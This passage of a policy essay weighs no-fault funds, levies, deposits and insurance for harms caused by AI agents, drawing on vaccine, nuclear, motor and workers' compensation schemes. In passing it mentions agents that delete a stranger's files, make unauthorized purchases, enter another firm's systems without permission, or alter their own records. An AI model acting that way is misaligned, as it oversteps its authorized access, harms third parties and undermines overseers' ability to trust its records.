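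The vaccine injury program is also slow. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters, the officials who decide these cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). After 240 days, claimants may withdraw and sue the manufacturer. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions, apparently so that his clients could sue over Gardasil, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The delay therefore weakens the protection from lawsuits that manufacturers got in return for the tax.

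Claimants still use lawyers even when they don't have to prove fault. HRSA's figures for the vaccine injury fund show that about 11 per cent of all spending has gone on lawyers' fees and costs, rising to 28 per cent in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year. The average award has fallen from about $1 million in 2010 to about $142,000, as more adults have claimed for injuries from flu shots. Proving what caused a sore shoulder may take nearly as much work as proving what caused a lifelong disability.

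The table of injuries saves some of this work, but the health secretary can change it. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (October 2026) describes a new effort by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to document health problems after vaccination. Kennedy spent years questioning vaccine safety before taking office. A secretary could drain the fund by adding injuries without good evidence, or shut out people with good claims by removing well-supported injuries.

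### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents that could bankrupt whoever caused them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover. The operator of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the operators in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the second layer comes to about $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge brings the total to just over $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress must decide whether to do more.

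This scheme is only partly no-fault. Victims claim against the reactor's owner and its insurers, and may have to prove negligence. The owner gives up the defence that it was not negligent only if the Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which it has never done.

It didn't do so in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers nevertheless began paying living expenses almost at once to families who had left the area. They asked the families to return whatever they didn't spend, and some did. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. People with simple, urgent losses did well, but those with disputed claims waited up to 24 years, until the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers' total bill, including legal costs, was about $71 million.

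The Act gives victims a much larger pool of money than one company could provide, but it also spreads the cost of one owner's carelessness over the whole industry. Suppose an accident does $2.5 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million. Reactor owners split the rest equally per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025), which comes to about $21 million for each one. If the company at fault owns only one reactor, it pays less than 1 per cent of the damage.

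Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions, and the Commission can withdraw a licence. Because owners share the bill for each other's accidents, they also have good reason to let inspectors into their plants. Months after Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and grade them. Fear of public hostility and new regulation probably mattered at least as much as the shared bill.

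### Do drivers take less care?

Car insurance provides the best-known test of whether people take fewer precautions when somebody else pays for the harm they cause. Between 1971 and 1975, sixteen American states made each driver's own insurer pay for injuries, whoever had caused the crash, and limited lawsuits over minor injuries. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimated that even modest limits on lawsuits halved the number of people who successfully claimed against another driver.

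Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. The no-fault states also required drivers to buy insurance, usually from the same date, so earlier researchers may have confused the effects of the two laws. To separate them, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that required insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. After allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they found about 6 per cent more road deaths per person under no-fault. Nationwide, that would be at least 2,400 deaths a year.

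States with stricter limits on lawsuits also had more deaths, which fits the theory. But when Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to having less data.

Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, used data on all states from 1968 to 1994 and also found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault. An earlier version of their work, which covered 1982 to 1994, put the increase at between 5.5 and 9.9 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Before adjustment, the fatal accident rate was about 15 per cent lower in no-fault states, but drivers in the other states sped more, drank more and drove more on dangerous rural roads. The result therefore depends on how well Cummins and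 colleagues adjusted for these differences, and for the chance that states adopt no-fault because they already have many accidents.

In a RAND study, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents*, Loughran (2001) compared accident trends in states that had adopted no-fault with trends elsewhere and found no clear effect on fatal accidents or on accidents in general. Earlier studies had conflicting results. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite.

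The disagreement is partly due to most no-fault laws taking effect in the early 1970s, around the time of an oil crisis and a new national 55 mph speed limit. These changed driving everywhere, but probably more in states with long, empty roads. A researcher who compares only the years just before and after each law has few deaths to count. Using decades of data provides more deaths but requires assuming that nothing besides the laws made the states' death rates diverge.

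The studies measure deaths, but no-fault laws mainly stop lawsuits over minor injuries. A driver who kills somebody can still be sued in nearly every no-fault state. For the laws to cause more deaths, drivers who worry less about minor crashes would have to become less careful in general. This is possible, but a 10 per cent increase in deaths would be surprisingly large for such an indirect effect.

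Insurance itself may matter as much as no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that road deaths rise by 2 per cent for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Laws requiring insurance cut that share by 2.4 points, so they should have raised deaths by nearly 5 per cent. Yet their main direct comparison found no significant rise after states passed these laws. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. That could be right, but relying on that explanation makes their estimate harder to trust. *On the Road Again*, a later study of the years 1982 to 2006, partly supports them, finding more road deaths where states had raised the minimum amount of insurance.

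Newer work on no-fault has mostly concerned cost. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2010) found that premiums and claims had grown faster in no-fault states, mainly because of medical bills. It also found that no-fault and other states had become more alike in how often people sued and exaggerated injuries. *The Impact of No-Fault Legislation on Automobile Insurance*, which covers 1994 to 2007, found that insurers had lower total losses under no-fault. These findings may not conflict, because costs can grow faster in one group of states and still be lower there. Neither study settles whether people drive worse under no-fault, because insurers' losses depend on the size of claims as well as the number of crashes.

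All these studies concern people who risk their own lives when they are careless. Someone who runs a red light may die in the crash, which is a much stronger reason to stop than a lawsuit that an insurer will pay for. A vaccine maker's managers face no such danger from a bad batch. No-fault might therefore reduce care more among firms whose mistakes hurt only other people than it does among drivers, and evidence that drivers stay just as careful would be little reason to expect the same of firms.

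### Employers and their premiums

Workers' compensation is better evidence about firms, because managers who save money on safety are rarely the people who get hurt. Many of them still have a financial reason to prevent accidents, since a large employer's premium depends partly on its own record. Insurers call this experience rating. A simplified version of the formula is

premium = standard premium × [*z* × (actual losses ÷ expected losses) + (1 − *z*)],

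where *z* runs from 0 to 1 and is larger for bigger firms, whose records depend less on luck. Suppose a factory and a bakery both pay the average 98 cents per $100 of wages, and both have losses 50 per cent higher than expected.

| | Annual wages | Standard premium | *z* | Premium after a bad record | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $50 million | $490,000 | 0.8 | $686,000 | $196,000 |
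| Bakery | $500,000 | $4,900 | 0.1 | $5,145 | $245 |

The factory might hire a safety manager to avoid paying another $196,000, but the bakery has little reason to do anything about $245.

The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied deaths at work in the United States around 1990. They compared states with more and less generous benefits, because higher benefits make each accident more expensive for a firm whose insurance premium depends on its accident record. They estimated that without workers' compensation, the death rate would be at least a fifth higher. They looked at deaths partly because generous benefits also encourage workers to report minor injuries, which can make a workplace seem more dangerous than it is.

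Moore and Viscusi compared workers' compensation with having no compensation, not with allowing employees to sue, so their result doesn't show that no-fault schemes make firms safer than lawsuits do. Historians have compared workers' compensation with lawsuits by studying the years when states switched from one to the other, and their findings are mixed. James Chelius found fewer deaths from machinery after the switch, while Price Fishback found more deaths in coal mines. Fishback's explanation is that miners worked out of their supervisors' sight, so their safety depended heavily on their own care, and they took more risks once they could expect compensation. Factory owners could more easily prevent accidents by putting guards on their machines.

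Later research supports experience rating, though less strongly than Moore and Viscusi's estimate might suggest. In 2007, Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed the available studies and found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. An employer can also lower its premium by contesting claims or persuading injured employees not to file them, and both look like better safety in the insurer's records. Deaths are much harder to hide, which is another reason to give some weight to Moore and Viscusi's work on deaths.

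Risk-based premiums can work for drivers too. Quebec moved to a public no-fault scheme for road injuries in 1978 and at first charged good and bad drivers much the same. In 1992, it began charging drivers more if they had traffic offences on their record. Georges Dionne and colleagues found that offences then fell by about 15 per cent, although drivers still couldn't sue each other over injuries. Cummins and colleagues had recommended something similar for American no-fault states.

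### What keeps firms careful without lawsuits

The tax that funds the vaccine programme doesn't depend on how safe a vaccine is. A manufacturer whose vaccine injures ten people in a million pays the same 75 cents as one whose vaccine injures nobody. Vaccines are still very safe. According to HRSA, about two people were compensated for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024. Manufacturers must persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a vaccine is safe before they can sell it, and they can lose the whole market if problems appear later.

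Doctors began giving babies RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1998. By the following summer, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage, and officials told doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. The reporting system grew out of the same 1986 law as the compensation fund. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports don't show that a vaccine caused the problem, but officials can use a sudden cluster to decide what to investigate. Compensation claims would have revealed the danger much more slowly, because the fund takes years to decide them.

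The best evidence that regulators reduce injuries comes from workplaces. California's safety agency chooses some firms for inspection at random, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones that inspectors hadn't visited. They reported in 2012 that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. All these employers already had workers' compensation, so inspections prevented injuries that premiums alone had not.

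Publicity can also have a large effect. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about firms with penalties above a certain amount. Johnson (2020) compared the areas around firms just above and just below that amount, and found that a press release made other local firms in the same industry follow the rules much more closely. The agency would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same effect. The press releases announced violations, not compensation claims. A fund that published each firm's claims might have a similar effect, but would also give firms another reason to discourage people from claiming.

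New Zealand has a regulator and levies that depend partly on a firm's record, but its workplaces are still dangerous. Hunt (2026) reports that workplace deaths were twice as high as in Australia and five times as high as in the United Kingdom. British employees can sue a negligent employer, so New Zealand's ban on lawsuits might explain part of the gap with the United Kingdom. But New Zealanders also do more farming and forestry, which are dangerous everywhere. Sir Owen Woodhouse, the judge whose 1967 report led to the scheme, would have been disappointed, because he ranked preventing accidents above both rehabilitating and compensating the people who have them (quoted by the Actuaries Institute).

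Most of these schemes also leave some way to punish the worst conduct. New Zealanders can't sue for compensation, but they can still seek exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer. In 2010, the country's Supreme Court ruled that defendants are liable for these damages only if they meant to cause harm or knowingly risked it. ACC still pays for the victim's treatment and lost earnings, so the victim doesn't depend on winning the case. Such lawsuits are rare, and there is little evidence on whether they make people more careful. Because the rule doesn't cover a manager who never considered the danger, the schemes have to rely on inspections and premiums to discourage ordinary carelessness.

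## Would a compensation fund suit harms by AI agents?

People harmed by AI systems seldom get any money. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to about 1,060 AI incidents, found compensation in only 65 of them, or 6 per cent. The true figure may be higher, since companies often keep settlements private. When companies did pay, they usually chose the amount or negotiated it through lawyers, and the people affected had little influence. A compensation fund would give victims a right to claim under published rules, but it could also let careless companies pass the cost of the harm they cause on to the fund's other contributors.

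### Harms that suit a fund

A fund is most useful when the loss is clear but there is nobody worth suing. If an untraceable agent deletes the photographer's folder, no liability rule will get her $2,000, but a fund that every operator pays into could. Britain's motor insurers already finance a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents could pay when an operator is bankrupt, or when a hundred agents crash a website together and nobody can work out how much each contributed.

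A fund could also pay for losses too small to justify a lawsuit, such as the $10 place on the gym's waiting list, but only if it handles claims cheaply. If checking each $10 claim cost $15, the fund would spend more on checking than on compensation.

Paying victims doesn't by itself make anyone more careful, and it can't help people who never learn that an agent harmed them. Some harms are also too spread out to price. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives lasting bias and the gradual loss of reliable information as examples. If thousands of agents slowly fill the web with bad medical advice, nearly everyone is a little worse informed, but nobody can list the victims or say what each one lost. A regulator could at least order companies to correct the advice.

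### The main proposals

The proposals differ mainly in who pays the victim and who bears the cost in the end.

| Proposal | Who pays the victim | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault fund | The fund | Developers or operators, through a levy |
| State scheme | The government | Taxpayers |
| Insurance first | An insurer | Whoever was responsible, if the insurer can make them pay |
| Deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | The operator that paid it |

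*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three policies. The stick is ordinary liability. The carrot is protection from lawsuits for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. The net is a no-fault fund. Its staff would check only that a harm happened and that it belongs to a listed category, such as an unauthorized purchase.

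Haykel's main worry about the net is that nobody has enough data on losses to set the levy. One remedy would be to start small, with a trial fund for financial agents' unauthorized transactions above some minimum amount. That minimum would probably exclude one of Haykel's own examples, in which OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission in 2025.

Tran supports paying victims without proof of fault but doubts that governments should provide the money. Vaccines protect the public, which gives taxpayers a reason to compensate the few people injured by them. AI companies develop their products mainly for profit, so a government-funded scheme could leave the public covering the losses while the companies keep the profits. Tran finds public money easier to justify when a government deploys the AI itself or develops it with a company.

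Under an insurance-first model, the victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about blame. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), published by the think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, borrows the idea from British law on self-driving cars. The car's insurer pays the injured person promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer can also sue where a victim wouldn't. The photographer's $2,000 may not justify a case against a developer, but an insurer that has paid 500 similar claims has $1 million to recover. However, most agents have no equivalent of a car's number plate or compulsory insurance.

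In 2021, Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued that AI strengthens the older case for compensating injured patients without proof of fault. When a doctor follows an AI system's advice and misses a tumour, the patient may be unable to show that the doctor, the hospital or the developer was careless. Hospitals suit such a scheme because they can identify their patients and keep records of their treatment.

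A fund for AI injuries alone would still have to decide whether the system's advice or the doctor's own judgement caused the mistake, a question that a fund for all medical injuries could skip. A fund for AI agents has the same difficulty. If a human assistant at the design studio had deleted the folder, the photographer would have lost as much but could not have claimed from the fund.

### Deposits

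Operators could instead set money aside before their agents do anything risky. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, designed a system that works as follows:

1. The operator locks up a deposit and agrees to rules on what the agent may touch, how to undo any damage, what counts as evidence and how to calculate the payment.
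2. If the agent causes damage, the system first tries to repair it, for example from a backup.
3. The deposit pays for whatever the repair didn't fix. The operator can't block the payment, because a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, holds the money.

A hosting company could require a $2,000 deposit before letting the studio's agent delete anything on the shared server. The system would restore the photographer's folder from the previous night's backup, but she would still lose six hours of work. It would be hard to tell from server records how long she spent editing, so an arbitrator would have to judge that part of her claim.

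In tests on a simulated database, deposits cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and automatic repair alone. Holding the deposits in an ordinary account run by one company worked just as well as holding them on a blockchain, so the blockchain is worth using only if people don't trust that company.

False claims are harder to deal with. Anyone may challenge a claim by staking money that it is false. If the claimant and the challenger each stake *b* dollars and investigating costs *c*, a challenge pays on average only when the chance that the claim is false exceeds (1 + *c*/*b*)/2. With stakes of $100 and a cost of $10, a challenger must be more than 55 per cent sure. With stakes of $20, the challenger must be more than 75 per cent sure, so more false claims will go unchallenged when the stakes are small.

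Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations from what the deposit covers, and would have agents get approval before taking actions that risk them. This is a sensible way to avoid putting a price on every harm, since the deposit covers only damage that repairs and money can mostly fix. But it can't pay out more than the amount deposited, and it doesn't cover anything the agent does outside the agreed rules. It would not have helped Hugging Face, since nobody had agreed to let OpenAI's agents enter its systems.

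Other versions differ in whom they protect. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an agent business puts up collateral for a particular job and may lose it after a failure such as an unauthorized transfer. This mainly protects the customer who ordered the job. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to post their own deposits, with larger ones for agents with bad reputations. Operators would be liable at first, but the system would gradually rely more on insurance and deposits. This shift would be risky for strangers, because an agent has too little reason to prevent losses larger than its deposit unless somebody else is liable for the rest.

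### How the levy can license harm

Suppose ten developers finance a fund. Nine of them each cause $1 million of harm a year. The tenth causes $5 million, all of which it could prevent by spending $1 million. If it does nothing, the fund pays out $14 million that year.

| Tenth developer's costs | Does nothing | Prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal levy | $1.4 million | $0.9 million levy + $1 million = $1.9 million |
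| Levy matched to its own record | $5 million | $1 million |

Under the equal levy, prevention saves the fund $5 million but saves the tenth developer only $0.5 million, so the developer doesn't prevent the harm. The other nine pay the remaining $4.5 million. In effect, the tenth developer can buy permission to harm people at a tenth of the full price, or a hundredth if the fund had a hundred developers. Under the matched levy, prevention saves the developer the whole $5 million, so it prevents the harm.

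The nine safer developers also have a complaint, since each pays $1.4 million for causing $1 million of harm. If they could leave, they probably would, and the fund would keep only its most harmful member. Haykel warns of this problem in voluntary schemes. Compulsory membership solves it but still gives the tenth developer no reason to reduce the harm it causes.

The levy can make prevention worthwhile even if it only partly depends on each developer's record. If a share *z* of the levy depends on a developer's own harm and everyone splits the rest equally, preventing the harm saves the tenth developer 5*z* + 0.5(1 − *z*) million dollars. That exceeds the $1 million cost of prevention when *z* is above one-ninth. A $4 million precaution would save the developer money only if *z* were above seven-ninths.

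Even if a levy exactly matches the harm, a developer can pay it and keep causing the harm. If prevention cost $6 million and the levy were $5 million, the developer would pay the levy every year and let the harm continue. That may be acceptable for accidental damage to files that people can restore. For worse harms, a court or regulator must be able to stop the activity however much the developer pays.

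In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects national funds with fixed levies to discourage caution more than any other form of insurance, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The American vaccine programme, with its flat tax and demanding regulator, fits that view. Trout's example is the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. But Haykel points out that this fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter, so a company that spills oil can still end up paying for it.

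It is hard to base the levy on past harm when agents keep changing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's losses come from much less capable agents. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices partly on how well agents perform in tests. Yao would also offer lower premiums for agents with good safeguards and charge more for those that can drift from their users' goals.

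### What insurers did in 2026

Ordinary insurance, like an equal levy, can make companies less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them or refusing to cover them.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, finds that these methods work best against rare disasters. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution seems to have made some firms pollute more, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the damage. This makes sense, because an insurer has more reason to send an engineer to one customer with a $100 million policy than to 10,000 customers with $10,000 policies. A small design studio will therefore probably get no more than a questionnaire from its insurer.

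Until recently, most insurance for AI existed only because companies' existing policies didn't mention AI, a situation lawyers call "silent AI". This began to change in January, when the organization that drafts standard wording for American liability insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). One excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, so a company with that exclusion would have no cover under the policy if its agent libelled a stranger. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, similar exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November, and most businesses hadn't checked theirs.

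Insurers that cover cyberattacks were more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most were clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. Munich Re, AXA XL and the start-up Armilla AI also sold special cover for problems such as false outputs and poor model performance. But a cyber policy normally pays after a security breach, and an agent can do damage with access that its operator deliberately gave it. The studio's agent did this, so the studio's insurer might refuse the claim.

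Some insurers were also discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organizations at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, and they recommend excluding losses from failures at those suppliers for now. They still think cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

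A fund that relied on these policies could fail when many victims needed it at once. Suppose a faulty update makes agents at 50,000 companies each delete $2,000 worth of a stranger's files. The total loss is $100 million, and insurers whose policies exclude failures by model suppliers would pay none of it. The fund would have to pay the victims from its own money unless the law required policies to cover such failures, and some insurers might then stop selling them.

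### Who can claim, and for how much

Third parties have the strongest claims because they never chose to deal with the agent, whereas users can choose their agents and limit what they spend. Paying users as well would raise the levy and might make them less careful. But the reporter whose agent bought unwanted eggs hadn't agreed to the purchase either. Haykel's trial fund would mostly help users like that reporter, while Tran is concerned with third parties.

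A fund would also have to decide whether to cover businesses. Hugging Face can buy insurance, and a few claims as large as its own could empty a small fund. But excluding all businesses would also exclude the photographer, so capping each business's claim seems fairer. Tran would also want a fund to reach victims in countries with weak courts. An international scheme for COVID-19 vaccines did this by offering compensation without proof of fault, even in conflict zones.

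Even if a fund doesn't require proof of fault, someone has to show that an agent caused the loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) warns that misbehaving agents may alter their own records, so records from the hosting company would be safer to use. Sometimes even these won't show which losses an agent caused. Suppose 100 customers each lose files worth $1,000, and the evidence shows that an agent destroyed 60 customers' files and a disk fault destroyed the rest, but not whose files the agent destroyed. If claimants must show that an agent was more likely than not the cause, all 100 get full payment. If the agent had destroyed only 40 customers' files, nobody would get anything under the same rule. Paying each customer $600 in the first case and $400 in the second would match the total harm the agent did, though no individual would get the right amount.

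Caps make a fund's costs easier to predict, which helps keep it solvent, but they leave the worst-hit victims with less than they lost. With a cap of $100 million per incident, 100,000 people who lost $5,000 each would get $1,000 each. A cap is easier to defend if victims can sue for the rest.

### Lawsuits, recovery and reports

Ending lawsuits would save money on lawyers, make companies' costs more predictable, and give companies a reason to accept the levy. Trout argues that insurers do more to prevent harm under a no-fault system, because under negligence rules they can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. The argument for keeping lawsuits is that they can expose carelessness, and it is stronger if the levy doesn't depend on each company's record.

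Haykel suggests some compromises. Victims could give up the right to sue over small losses but keep it for serious ones, as many American states do for car accidents. Or companies that pass an audit could gain protection from lawsuits by their own customers while remaining liable to third parties. The second option suits agents well because customers, unlike the photographer, can negotiate the terms of a contract.

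A fund could also pay victims at once and then recover the money from companies that were reckless. This may bring back the arguments about blame that the fund was meant to avoid, but the victim would already have the money, and the fund would have more time and better lawyers than the victim. In the ten-developer example, even with an equal levy, the tenth developer would prevent the harm if it expected the fund to recover the full amount more than one time in nine. The drawback is that a developer that was careless but not reckless would still pay only its equal share.

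A matched levy or a right of recovery also gives companies a reason to hide harm. Suppose reporting a $5 million harm raises a developer's levy by $5 million, while the fund has a 40 per cent chance of discovering a harm that the developer doesn't report. Keeping quiet then costs the developer $2 million on average. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fund charged more than $12.5 million for each unreported harm it discovered. Developers can avoid this extra charge by reporting, so it doesn't encourage them to hide harm, whereas larger damages for every harm would.

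Trout and colleagues would require companies to disclose severe incidents and let them report other incidents anonymously, as American pilots and air traffic controllers can. Anonymity probably leads to more reports of near misses, but a victim can't learn from an anonymous report whom to ask for compensation. A duty to report would therefore have to include telling the people affected.

### Catastrophes

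A fund large enough to pay for the worst possible accident would have to hold enormous sums it might never use. A government could instead promise to pay for damage above some limit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction and grounded flights. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way.

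The objection is that developers who expect a rescue have less reason to prevent a disaster. Tran suggests looking at the nuclear industry. In European countries that follow the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the accident happened adds at least €500 million, and the member countries together add at least €300 million, for a total of at least €1.5 billion. The plant's operator is liable for everything, whoever was at fault. Choosing one liable party is harder for AI, since a small company that adapts a foreign model can't bear the losses that a power station's owner can.

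Trout would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer that they own together. Each would then have a reason to check on the others, as the owners of American reactors do. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, since it would just be promising to pay itself. A government could cover losses above the insurance limit with a loan that developers would repay through later levies, but this would work only if enough of them survived the disaster.

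### Whether anyone answers for the wrong

Supporters of corrective justice object on more basic grounds that a fund can give the photographer her $2,000, but a careless studio still hasn't repaired the wrong it did her. Most of the money comes from companies that never touched her files. Tran describes a similar dispute over the Paris Convention, when Germany and Austria resisted making the plant's operator solely liable because the rule, though it made it easy for victims to claim, let other negligent parties avoid responsibility.

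The objection applies most clearly when the studio is easy to identify and plainly careless. It doesn't apply when everyone was careful, because nobody did anything wrong. When nobody can trace the agent, someone may have wronged the photographer, but refusing to pay her would not make that person answer for it.

In that case, the fund could pay her and also require the studio to explain what happened, apologize and repay the money. But the studio would still be answering to the fund rather than to her. Letting her sue as well would deal with this, provided the court returned to the fund whatever she had already received. She could then get a judgment that the studio had wronged her, even if all the money went to the fund.
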